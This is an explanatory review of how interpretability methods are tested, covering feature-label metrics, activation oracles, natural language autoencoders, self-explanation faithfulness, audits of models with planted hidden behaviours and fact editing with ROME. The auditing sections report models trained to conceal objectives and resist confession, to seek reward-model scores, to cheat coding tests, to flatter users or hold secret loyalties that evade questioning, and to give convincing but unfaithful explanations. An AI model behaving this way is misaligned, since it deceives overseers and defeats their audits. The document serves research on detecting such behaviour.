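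Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks for the metrics used to score descriptions. Both start from a correct list of the inputs to which each concept applies. The missing labels test removes about half of the inputs at random, which makes the label too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which makes the label too broad. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases. The team ran both checks on real units from vision and language models and on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of the neurons in every version.

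| Metric | Score fell after removing labels (real units) | Score fell after adding labels (real units) | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | No |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | No |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
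| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |

Of the 18 metrics, only the last five passed. Correlation was one of them, but not in the form Bills and colleagues used. To save money, they drew half the test passages from those that activate the neuron most and the other half at random. In the pets example, a sample of the 10 active passages and 10 random ones would contain none of the other animals about nine times in ten. "Animal" would then predict the activations just as well as "pet".

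The recommended metrics also did well in a second comparison, on neurons with a known function, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how consistently each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation had the highest average, 0.88, but fell to 0.66 with the top-and-random sample. Precision had failed a sanity check but scored 0.80 here, almost level with F1 at 0.81, perhaps because few of the incorrect labels were narrower versions of the correct ones.

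Even a good metric can't show that a label names the right property. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) notes Bills and colleagues' own warning that a label may score well because it describes something correlated with what the neuron responds to. Such a label can fail when the data change.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Simulation scoring also doesn't measure a unit's effect on the output. In the first toy network, "favourable review" would label h2's activations perfectly, even though h2 has no effect on anything. Yet people often use one label to describe both what activates a unit and what the unit does.

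Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give an example of a feature whose inputs and effects point to different descriptions. The feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it pushes the model towards the concept of war. Only together do these facts suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

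The researchers therefore tested each label twice. For the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first five produce higher activation on average. For the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model continues neutral openings such as "I think", then do the same with two random features. A judge reads the label and the three sets of text and picks the set the label describes, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

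The labels came from three sources: the texts that activate a feature most, the words the logit lens associates with it, and the words whose scores change most when it is amplified. On neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labels from activating texts passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for the logit lens and 74% for amplification. The order reversed on the output test. For SAE features in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds), labels from activating texts passed it 49% of the time, compared with 57% for the logit lens and 55% for amplification. Labels that combined the sources passed about 66% of the time.

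The input test is lenient, since "dog" and "animal" would both probably pass it for the pets neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that tests based on newly written inputs tend to favour labels that are too narrow. The output test is noisy, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge, and GPT-4o mini both wrote the labels and judged them. But the reversal appeared across models and types of feature, and it fits the finding that features chosen for their effect on the output are better for steering.

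Gur-Arieh and colleagues also took 100 features whose labels had passed both tests and compared, by hand, the label from activating texts with the label from the logit lens. The two were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the logit-lens label was a more general version of the other, and for another 23% the labels described different aspects of the feature that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear connection.

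Researchers can also use labels based on outputs to activate features that had seemed inactive only because of the choice of texts. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma SAEs were "dead", meaning that no text in the reference collection had activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the words that these features promote or suppress, and activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. For most of the features they activated, a start-of-text marker and one other word or fragment was enough.

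### Whether people can point to a feature and name it

Many of these tests use language models in place of people, although the labels are meant for people to use. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well people understood SAE features from six image models. Participants saw an artificial image designed to activate a feature, nine natural images that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active in them. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. Others described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

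Earlier studies usually asked people which of two new images would activate a unit. Colin and colleagues found that people could often answer by elimination. When the researchers replaced the helpful example images with nearly uninformative ones, participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another. The first model had looked more interpretable in an earlier study, at 83% against 80%, but the second looked more interpretable when scores were measured from these new baselines.

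In the table, a pointing score of 50 is chance. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and the image regions that activate the feature, with chance at about 0.19. The researchers measured plausibility with CLIP, which is also one of the six models tested, but they report that the results were stable when they measured it with other models. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

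| Model | Pointing | Plausibility of names | Agreement on names | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The four lowest-scoring models are foundation models, which developers train for general use. All four scored below ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labelled images. Models whose features were easy to point to also tended to have features that were easy to name (r = 0.84 for plausibility), although six models is a small sample for a correlation. DINOv2 came last on pointing and agreement, but people were most confident that they understood its features, so a study that measured only confidence would have ranked it first.

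The pointing task scores clicks against a heatmap, which is itself produced by an explanation method. Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with a different method and got broadly the same ranking. Both tasks test only whether participants know what activates a feature, so a participant could score perfectly without knowing how the feature affects the output.

### Describing a single activation

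A label summarises one unit over many inputs, while some newer systems describe a model's activations on a single input. An activation oracle (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two language models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards a close match between the original and rebuilt activations, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

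Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, which makes these systems hard to test. Suppose a model reads a sentence about the United States, and a researcher asks an oracle about the country's currency. The oracle could recover the words "United States" from the activation and answer "dollar" from its own knowledge. The answer would be correct even if the first model had computed nothing about currencies. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call this shortcut "text inversion" in *Building Better Activation Oracles*.

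Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier systems for privileged information. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model without extra training, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. The questions covered six kinds of fact, including countries' currencies and athletes' sports.

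When Llama-3.1-8B was both the model under study and the model describing it, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. Llama also scored 64% when it read only the original text and the question, without any activations. The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Given only this reconstruction and the question, Llama again averaged 64%, although LIT did clearly better on the two kinds of question about athletes. High scores on these questions are therefore not evidence that a system reads anything beyond the input.

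For a harder test, Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, and confirmed that it had learned them. The describing models, which had never seen the biographies, scored 0% on all six attributes. When the setup was reversed so that only the describing model knew about the people, LIT still gave the correct attributes between 12% and 45% of the time. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the facts could not have come from the activations.

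The zeros are less conclusive than they look, because the facts may have been hard for any method to read. In a related experiment, a probe trained directly on the activations scored only 18% to 38%, about the same as LIT.

### Controls for guessing the input

A text-only baseline is the most basic control, and Li and colleagues use a stronger one based on invented people. Li and colleagues also suggest asking questions that the two models would answer differently, to see whether the description reflects the model under study.

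Bauer and colleagues built several controls into AObench, a set of tests for activation oracles. One test uses activations from identical words that follow different text. If the oracle's output is the same both times, it is probably using only those words. If the output changes, the oracle must be using something else, but that could still be information about the earlier text, so passing doesn't fully rule out inversion. They also trained a comparison model on the text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they were too unsure of this result to treat it as strong evidence.

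Another approach is to train a secret word into a model that never writes it, then see whether the oracle can find it. Bauer and colleagues found that a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only the cases where at least eight answers agreed, 94.3% of the answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases were kept. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) likewise found in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that agreement over 20 answers gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers. Agreement would not reveal a mistake that an oracle made every time.

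*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes inversion an explicit step, in which a model turns the activation back into text without seeing any question. Readers can then at least compare the recovered text with the original.

### What reconstruction can show

NLAs have a test built into their training. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance from the mean activation),

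which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a system that always returns the average activation. Šekrst and Geld report values of about 0.6 to 0.8 for Anthropic's NLAs on three Claude models. They argue that this shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a description can do so while misdescribing what the activation does.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) point out that repeating the original text could also satisfy the training objective. They followed NLAs for Qwen3-8B through training and found that reconstruction kept improving while some useful abilities declined. For example, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen had answered without showing its working.

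The NLA's descriptions did contain some information that Qwen couldn't report. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen guessed a blogger's age, a book's period or a writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone, so the information was available in the text. The NLA showed that Qwen's activations contained more of that information than Qwen could report.

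*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from describing it correctly. In its experiment, the NLA's own reconstructor was used to match activations with descriptions, and it picked the right description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time, which is hardly distinguishable from guessing given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. The experiment covers one NLA, treats the NLA's original descriptions as true, and alters only claims that a reader could check against the conversation. It does not test claims about the model's own processing, which matter most for oversight.

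Denamganaï proposes such near-miss rivals as a standard test. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also judges each claim separately, and it measures the chance level by comparing reconstructions with mismatched activations.

Interventions provide a further check. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which an NLA's description of Claude's activations, partway through a rhyming couplet, mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". Researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This supports the claim that the described state affects the rhyme, though the steering may just push the model towards the new word, much as an instruction would.

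The same problem affects descriptions in which a model believes it is being tested. Steering and more realistic prompts change how often these descriptions appear, but Šekrst and Geld point out that this would also happen if the activation only represented that a prompt looked artificial. Testing artificial-looking prompts from real users would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

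## Testing explanations of what a model does

A label for a neuron or feature describes one small part of a model, but people who use a model usually want to know why it gave a particular answer. A good explanation should let them do something they couldn't do without it, and each use needs its own test. A doctor might use an explanation to predict what the model will conclude about the next patient, an engineer to find the cause of an error, and an auditor to discover a behaviour that nobody had mentioned.

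### Predicting the next answer

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A user asks a language model whether dolphins swim, and it answers yes and explains that "all aquatic animals swim". The user would then expect it to answer yes for starfish too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the user.

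Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed measuring this in two ways. Precision is how well a reader's predictions match the model's actual answers, and generality is how far the explanation applies beyond the original question. But they measured predictions only with the explanation, and a reader might have predicted the same answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore subtract a baseline:

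simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

They also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without the explanation).

Suppose a model decides whether to approve loans, and a reader predicts its decisions on 100 new applications. The reader gets 70 right without the explanation and 79 with it. The gain is 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09. Dividing this by the reader's error rate without the explanation, 0.30, gives a normalised gain of 0.3, so the explanation removed 30% of the reader's errors. A rise from 90 to 93 is a gain of 0.03, but the normalised gain is again 0.3. A negative gain means the reader would have done better without the explanation.

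An explanation can raise this score by stating the answer. Suppose the reader predicts the same decisions that the explanations are about, and gets 60 out of 100 right without seeing the explanations. Explanations that end with "so I approved the loan" or "so I rejected it" would raise this to 100, a gain of 0.4, even if the model had invented every reason in them.

Using new applications reduces the problem, but they often resemble the old ones. If the model decides 80 of the 100 new cases the same way as the originals, a reader who learns the original decisions from the explanations can score 80 by repeating them. That is a gain of 0.2, even though the reader knows nothing about the model's reasons. Showing the original decision in both conditions removes this gain, because the reader can then score 80 without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this design,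 as do Mayne and colleagues.

The new inputs also have to be close enough to the original for the explanation to apply. Mayne and colleagues cite an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1 gram. If the new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader can't predict the model's answer from that explanation alone, because it doesn't include the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

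### How much models' own explanations help

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models' explanations of their own answers, known as self-explanations. Most questions described a person by a few features and asked for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each new question used a real entry from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. Five language models acted as readers and made predictions for 7,000 pairs of original and new questions.

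Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains of 11% to 36.5%. Some of this could have come from general knowledge, since a weak reader might learn from an explanation which symptoms matter in heart disease without learning anything specific to the model. To check, Mayne and colleagues also tried explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

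*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of such self-knowledge in a different test. The researchers trained two models on identical data about how changes to a prompt affected one of them. That model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model predicted it. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because these models learned to predict behaviour rather than explain it.

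In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had both people and language models read the explanations. People saw a yes-or-no question, the answer given by a "robot" (GPT-4) and a follow-up question. They then had to predict the robot's next answer instead of giving their own opinion. They predicted more accurately when they also saw GPT-4's explanations.

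For the language models, the average gain was about 0.3 for a weaker reader and 0.15 for a stronger one. The same explanations can therefore look twice as useful when tested with a weaker reader. The best kind of follow-up question also differed between the two readers. On one kind, the weaker reader's accuracy without explanations was only 0.405, worse than a coin toss. Readers could apparently decline to guess, which probably counted as an error. If so, some of the gain may have come from explanations making readers more willing to answer.

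### Convincing explanations that mislead

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's reasoning. In *The XAI alignment problem*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue against scoring explanations on plausibility, because a method could learn to imitate the reasons people give without reflecting the model's reasons. Explanations for wrong answers would then be as convincing as those for right answers, and users couldn't tell which answers to reject.

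Jin and colleagues also describe their earlier study, in which neurosurgeons assessed heatmaps explaining how a model graded brain tumours. The surgeons found it confusing when a heatmap highlighted unexpected regions, and they preferred heatmaps that missed some important regions. If the model had relied on an unexpected region, the surgeons would have preferred the less faithful heatmap.

Simulatability tests can catch convincing explanations that are false. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the principle still implied going straight, but the model chose to swerve into the men. Depending on the model, between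 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning they led all five readers to the wrong prediction.

Some of these failures may be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations to the same question, so a single run is not definitive evidence about faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per question. GPT-5.2 might have chosen differently on another run, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

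When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain themselves, the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. These claims misled strong readers, although the explanations still helped weak readers predict the model. With only weak readers, the training would have looked successful. The readers in both this study and Mayne and colleagues' study were language models, so neither study measured how convincing people would find the false explanations.

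A high gain also doesn't prove that an explanation describes the mechanism correctly. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation with a normalised gain of 1 "perfectly faithful", but the false explanation that the first toy network averages h1 and h2 would also have a gain of 1.

### Finding the cause of an error

Karvonen and colleagues also tested explanations of mistakes that models make in ordinary use. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B about code containing a function called randomNum. Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The cause was the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min". When the researchers changed these to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

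The researchers automated this kind of investigation with a system called CHIVE, which looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts. A language model then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. The researchers used the resulting large set of edits, whose effects were known, to test whether tools that examine a model's internals help explain its behaviour.

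In the test, a language model acting as the predictor reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The test includes only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by at most 15, so that the right answers are clear. In some runs, the predictor could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The table gives the AUROC for edits tested on Gemma.

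| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The predictors did take the tools into account. With the NLA, Opus more often concluded that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

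The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 edits that had changed the behaviour. In one conversation, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. As with h2 in the toy network, the tools had detected relevant concepts but not their effects.

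The researchers did not allow steering or patching, because a predictor could have used them to approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result, so the finding applies only to tools that read activations. The prediction task is also only a stand-in for practical use, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit. Internal tools would be more valuable for questions that editing the prompt cannot answer.

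### Searching for a planted behaviour

In the tests so far, the reader already knows which behaviour to explain, but an auditor may not. To test auditors, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask people or other models to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a game of this kind with human teams in March 2025, using a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward model, a program that rates answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, so this result alone doesn't show how much SAEs contributed. Human games are also hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't play again.

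AuditBench uses a language model as the auditor instead. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to show each behaviour, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of unrevealing answers alone or with a method that also penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

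The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if a judge model rated any of them correct. The researchers did 16 runs for every combination of model and tool.

Some of the tools need more access than an ordinary chat provides, but not access to the model's internals. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with particular words. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue a text outside the chat format. Each tool also had an assisted version, in which a helper model wrote varied prompts.

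| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty (an internal tool) | 22.3% |

The effect of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Among models given the milder training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that had learned the behaviour from documents. The difference was less than a percentage point for those that had learned it from conversations. When the training also penalised confessions, the tools lowered success by 3.5 percentage points for the document models and 3.8 for the conversation models.

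Sometimes an internal tool helped a lot. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and an auditor that could only chat with it discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, the auditor succeeded in 8, because the features led it to ask about AI policy. But it did even better with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with assisted prefilling.

In other cases, the auditor failed to use what the tool had found. One model cheated on coding tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor only asked general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty made models claim to misbehave in ways they didn't, so the auditor followed false leads.

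The comparison also favours the assisted tools because the helper model could write prompts suited to the auditor's suspicions, whereas the SAE, the activation oracle and the logit lens read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. Those activations may contain little trace of a behaviour that appears only in a particular context. The results therefore show how useful these versions of the tools were, and internal access may be able to offer more.

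*Pando* (2026) warns that an internal tool may seem useful only because the auditor who has it also gets more informative answers from the model. Its benchmark therefore gives auditors with and without the tool the same record of questions and answers. When the model explained itself faithfully, prompting matched or beat every internal method.

But questioning a model doesn't always work. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models with a secret loyalty. Five questioning techniques failed to detect it in any run, even when the auditors knew what triggered it. Detection improved modestly when the auditors also knew whom the loyalty served. Internal tools could help most with models like these, if they can find something that questioning misses.

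### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Planting a behaviour can leave clues that a natural one would not. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models false facts through synthetic documents. They found that quirks in how the documents were written often let auditors uncover a false fact by asking the model whether it had any "surprising beliefs". Similar clues can help tools that examine a model's internals. In the secret-word test of activation oracles, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active although nothing in the prompt mentions it. Looking for such a concept wouldn't explain Gemma's mistake about randomNum, because the words that caused it were in the prompt.

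Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless behaviours in small models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each behaviour and adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed the behaviour about equally often. Internal tools still found the behaviour much more easily in some versions than in others, and the training method that made it easiest to find differed between behaviours.

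Two methods often made the behaviour harder to find. One added it to the data for a normal stage of the model's training, which is probably closer to how natural behaviours arise. The other trained a second model on the first model's outputs. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the original models but 16.3% in the second models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the second models don't inherit the unnatural style of the original training data. Mixing in unrelated data, which should also make training more realistic, had no consistent effect.

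Most of these tests compared the altered model with the model it came from, which makes the behaviour easier to find. An auditor of a newly released model may have nothing suitable to compare it with. On the other hand, the tested models had only about a billion parameters, and larger models with more serious behaviours might give different results.

A tool's usefulness also depends on the type of behaviour being tested for. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditor looked for biases planted in 163 medical models. Three internal tools all helped it find racial bias, but steering lowered its success rate for age bias by 21 percentage points.

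Internal tools may have done better in AuditBench than in CHIVE because AuditBench's behaviours were planted and CHIVE's were natural, but the tasks also differed. AuditBench's auditor has to discover what the behaviour is, whereas CHIVE's predictor knows the behaviour and has to decide what caused it. A tool that is good at suggesting possibilities but bad at choosing between them could therefore do better in AuditBench.

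Karvonen and colleagues doubt that suggestions alone are worth much when the behaviour is already known. For four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, they gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. The models named the same cause in their first three guesses in 60% to 100% of attempts, depending on the case and the model.

### Internal evidence in a system card

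A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, cite the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and an earlier one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For these cards, Anthropic used internal tools to investigate questions such as whether a model suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.

No test could confirm the answers directly, because nobody had an independent record of what the model suspected, so the evidence for them has to come from how well the tools work on other questions. Karvonen and colleagues note that the cards present most such findings with caveats. The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find planted behaviours, but they added nothing in CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues consider this failure to help a bad sign for cases that are harder to check.

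CHIVE tests only whether a tool helps to identify what caused a behaviour. A tool that fails at this might still detect that a model suspects it is being tested, but a developer would need further evidence to claim that the suspicion made the model behave well.

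## Does locating a behaviour show where to change it?

The part of a model that produces an unwanted behaviour seems the obvious place to intervene. Researchers can test this by locating a behaviour in many cases, trying to change it in each one, and checking whether the changes work better where the localisation evidence is stronger.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced a way to locate facts, called causal tracing, and a way to change them, called ROME. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", causal tracing works like this:

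1. The model reads the prompt and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. They run the noisy prompt again, but at one position in the text they restore the original activations of a few neighbouring layers.
4. They measure how much of the lost probability returns.

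This is activation patching, used to repair a damaged run. As a fraction,

tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) ÷ (p original − p noisy).

If restoring some layers brings the probability back to 0.5, the tracing effect is 0.499 ÷ 0.922, or 0.54. A large effect suggests that those layers carry information about where the Space Needle is.

ROME edits the weights of a single MLP layer. It treats them as a memory that stores pairs, such as a landmark and its city, and rewrites one pair so that the model gives a new, false answer. Meng and colleagues' tracing results, averaged over many facts, pointed to early-to-middle layers, so ROME edits layer 6 by default in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

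Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing also predicts how well an edit will work for an individual fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edited them at nine different layers, and scored each edit as

rewrite score = (p after − p before) ÷ (1 − p before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. If the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, the score should be higher at layers with a larger tracing effect.

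At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact (the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores (R² = 0.947), the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. Once we know which layer ROME edited, knowing where tracing located the fact barely improves our prediction of how well the edit worked.

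These figures need careful interpretation because ROME nearly always worked. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Much of the 0.947 probably reflects the last layer's poor results, as the other layers had few failures for tracing to predict. But the result also held for a second model, a second dataset, another localisation method, and scores based on reworded prompts or on related facts that should have stayed the same.

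Tracing located many individual facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME could usually change those facts by editing layer 6. The link between tracing and editing had looked stronger than it was because both favour the early-to-middle layers on average.

### Making the edit match the trace

Tracing and ROME differ in what they try to do. Tracing restores a true answer to a noisy prompt, while ROME inserts a false answer to a normal one. Hase and colleagues suspected that this mismatch might hide a connection, so they tried four other kinds of edit. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the original edit made "Sweden" more likely. The new edits did the following:

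- made the model give the answer it had given when the subject was noisy
- made "Spain" less likely
- made "Spain" more likely
- made "Spain" more likely even when the subject was noisy.

They called the last of these Fact Forcing. It has little practical use, but has the same input, target answer and goal as causal tracing. They tried every kind of edit with ROME, with a related method that spreads the change over several layers, and with fine-tuning of one or five layers.

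In Fact Forcing, tracing effects did correlate with edit success. With fine-tuning, the tracing effect explained an additional 3% of the variation in edit success, compared with about 1.5% in the other experiments. The correlation was statistically significant but too weak to help anyone choose a layer. The choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average in these experiments, so tracing could have explained much more. Someone doing Fact Forcing would still do better to ignore tracing and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

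The mismatch therefore explains part of the gap, but removing most of the mismatch left most of the gap in place. Even in Fact Forcing, tracing still differs from editing because it replaces activations for a single run, whereas an edit changes the weights permanently.

Hase and colleagues suggest that editing one layer can override a fact stored in another. Suppose three layers add 0, 1 and 0 to the model's running total, for a final total of 1. Tracing would correctly point to the second layer, but we could raise the total to 5 by adding 4 at any of the three. Real layers are less interchangeable, because each one responds to what the earlier layers have added. The researchers acknowledge that this makes it surprising that ROME works at so many layers.

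They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. It helped show that the last word of the subject matters for recalling a fact, and ROME works better there than at other words. In their view, tracing shows where a model carries information, but people who edit facts need to know where a change will have the desired effect. Their evidence comes from short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the results might differ for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

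### Locating the step that looks up a fact

Adding 4 at the third layer gives the right total but leaves the old 1 in place. If another kind of question made the model use the total from before the third layer, the old answer would come back. The location of an edit could therefore affect how thoroughly it removes the old fact, even if it barely affects whether the new answer appears.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested this with facts about which sport an athlete plays, as well as the kind of facts that Hase and colleagues had used. Earlier research had described how a model recalls an athlete's sport in three stages. The model combines the parts of the name, looks up the sport, and then extracts it as the answer. Causal tracing and similar methods rank components by their effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues suspected that these methods tend to select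 components from the extraction stage, which many facts share, so that editing those components would leave the stored fact unchanged.

They searched for the lookup stage instead. For the sports facts, they trained a probe at each layer to read the athlete's sport and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. The other facts had too many possible answers for probing, so they used patching, first to find the components that write directly to the answer and then to find the MLPs that influence the answer through those components.

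They then fine-tuned only the chosen components in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had to learn new answers for 16 or 64 facts while keeping its other knowledge. To compare the localisation methods fairly, they limited each one to the same number of parameters.

Guo and colleagues tried to recover the old answers by asking multiple-choice questions. They also retrained the edited models on the original answers to half of the edited facts, to see whether the other half returned. Edits at the lookup stage held up best in both tests, with the old answers returning more slowly or not at all. Editing places chosen by their effect on the output was often no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes worse. Editing random MLPs also worked less well than editing the lookup layers, so the advantage didn't come merely from editing MLPs.

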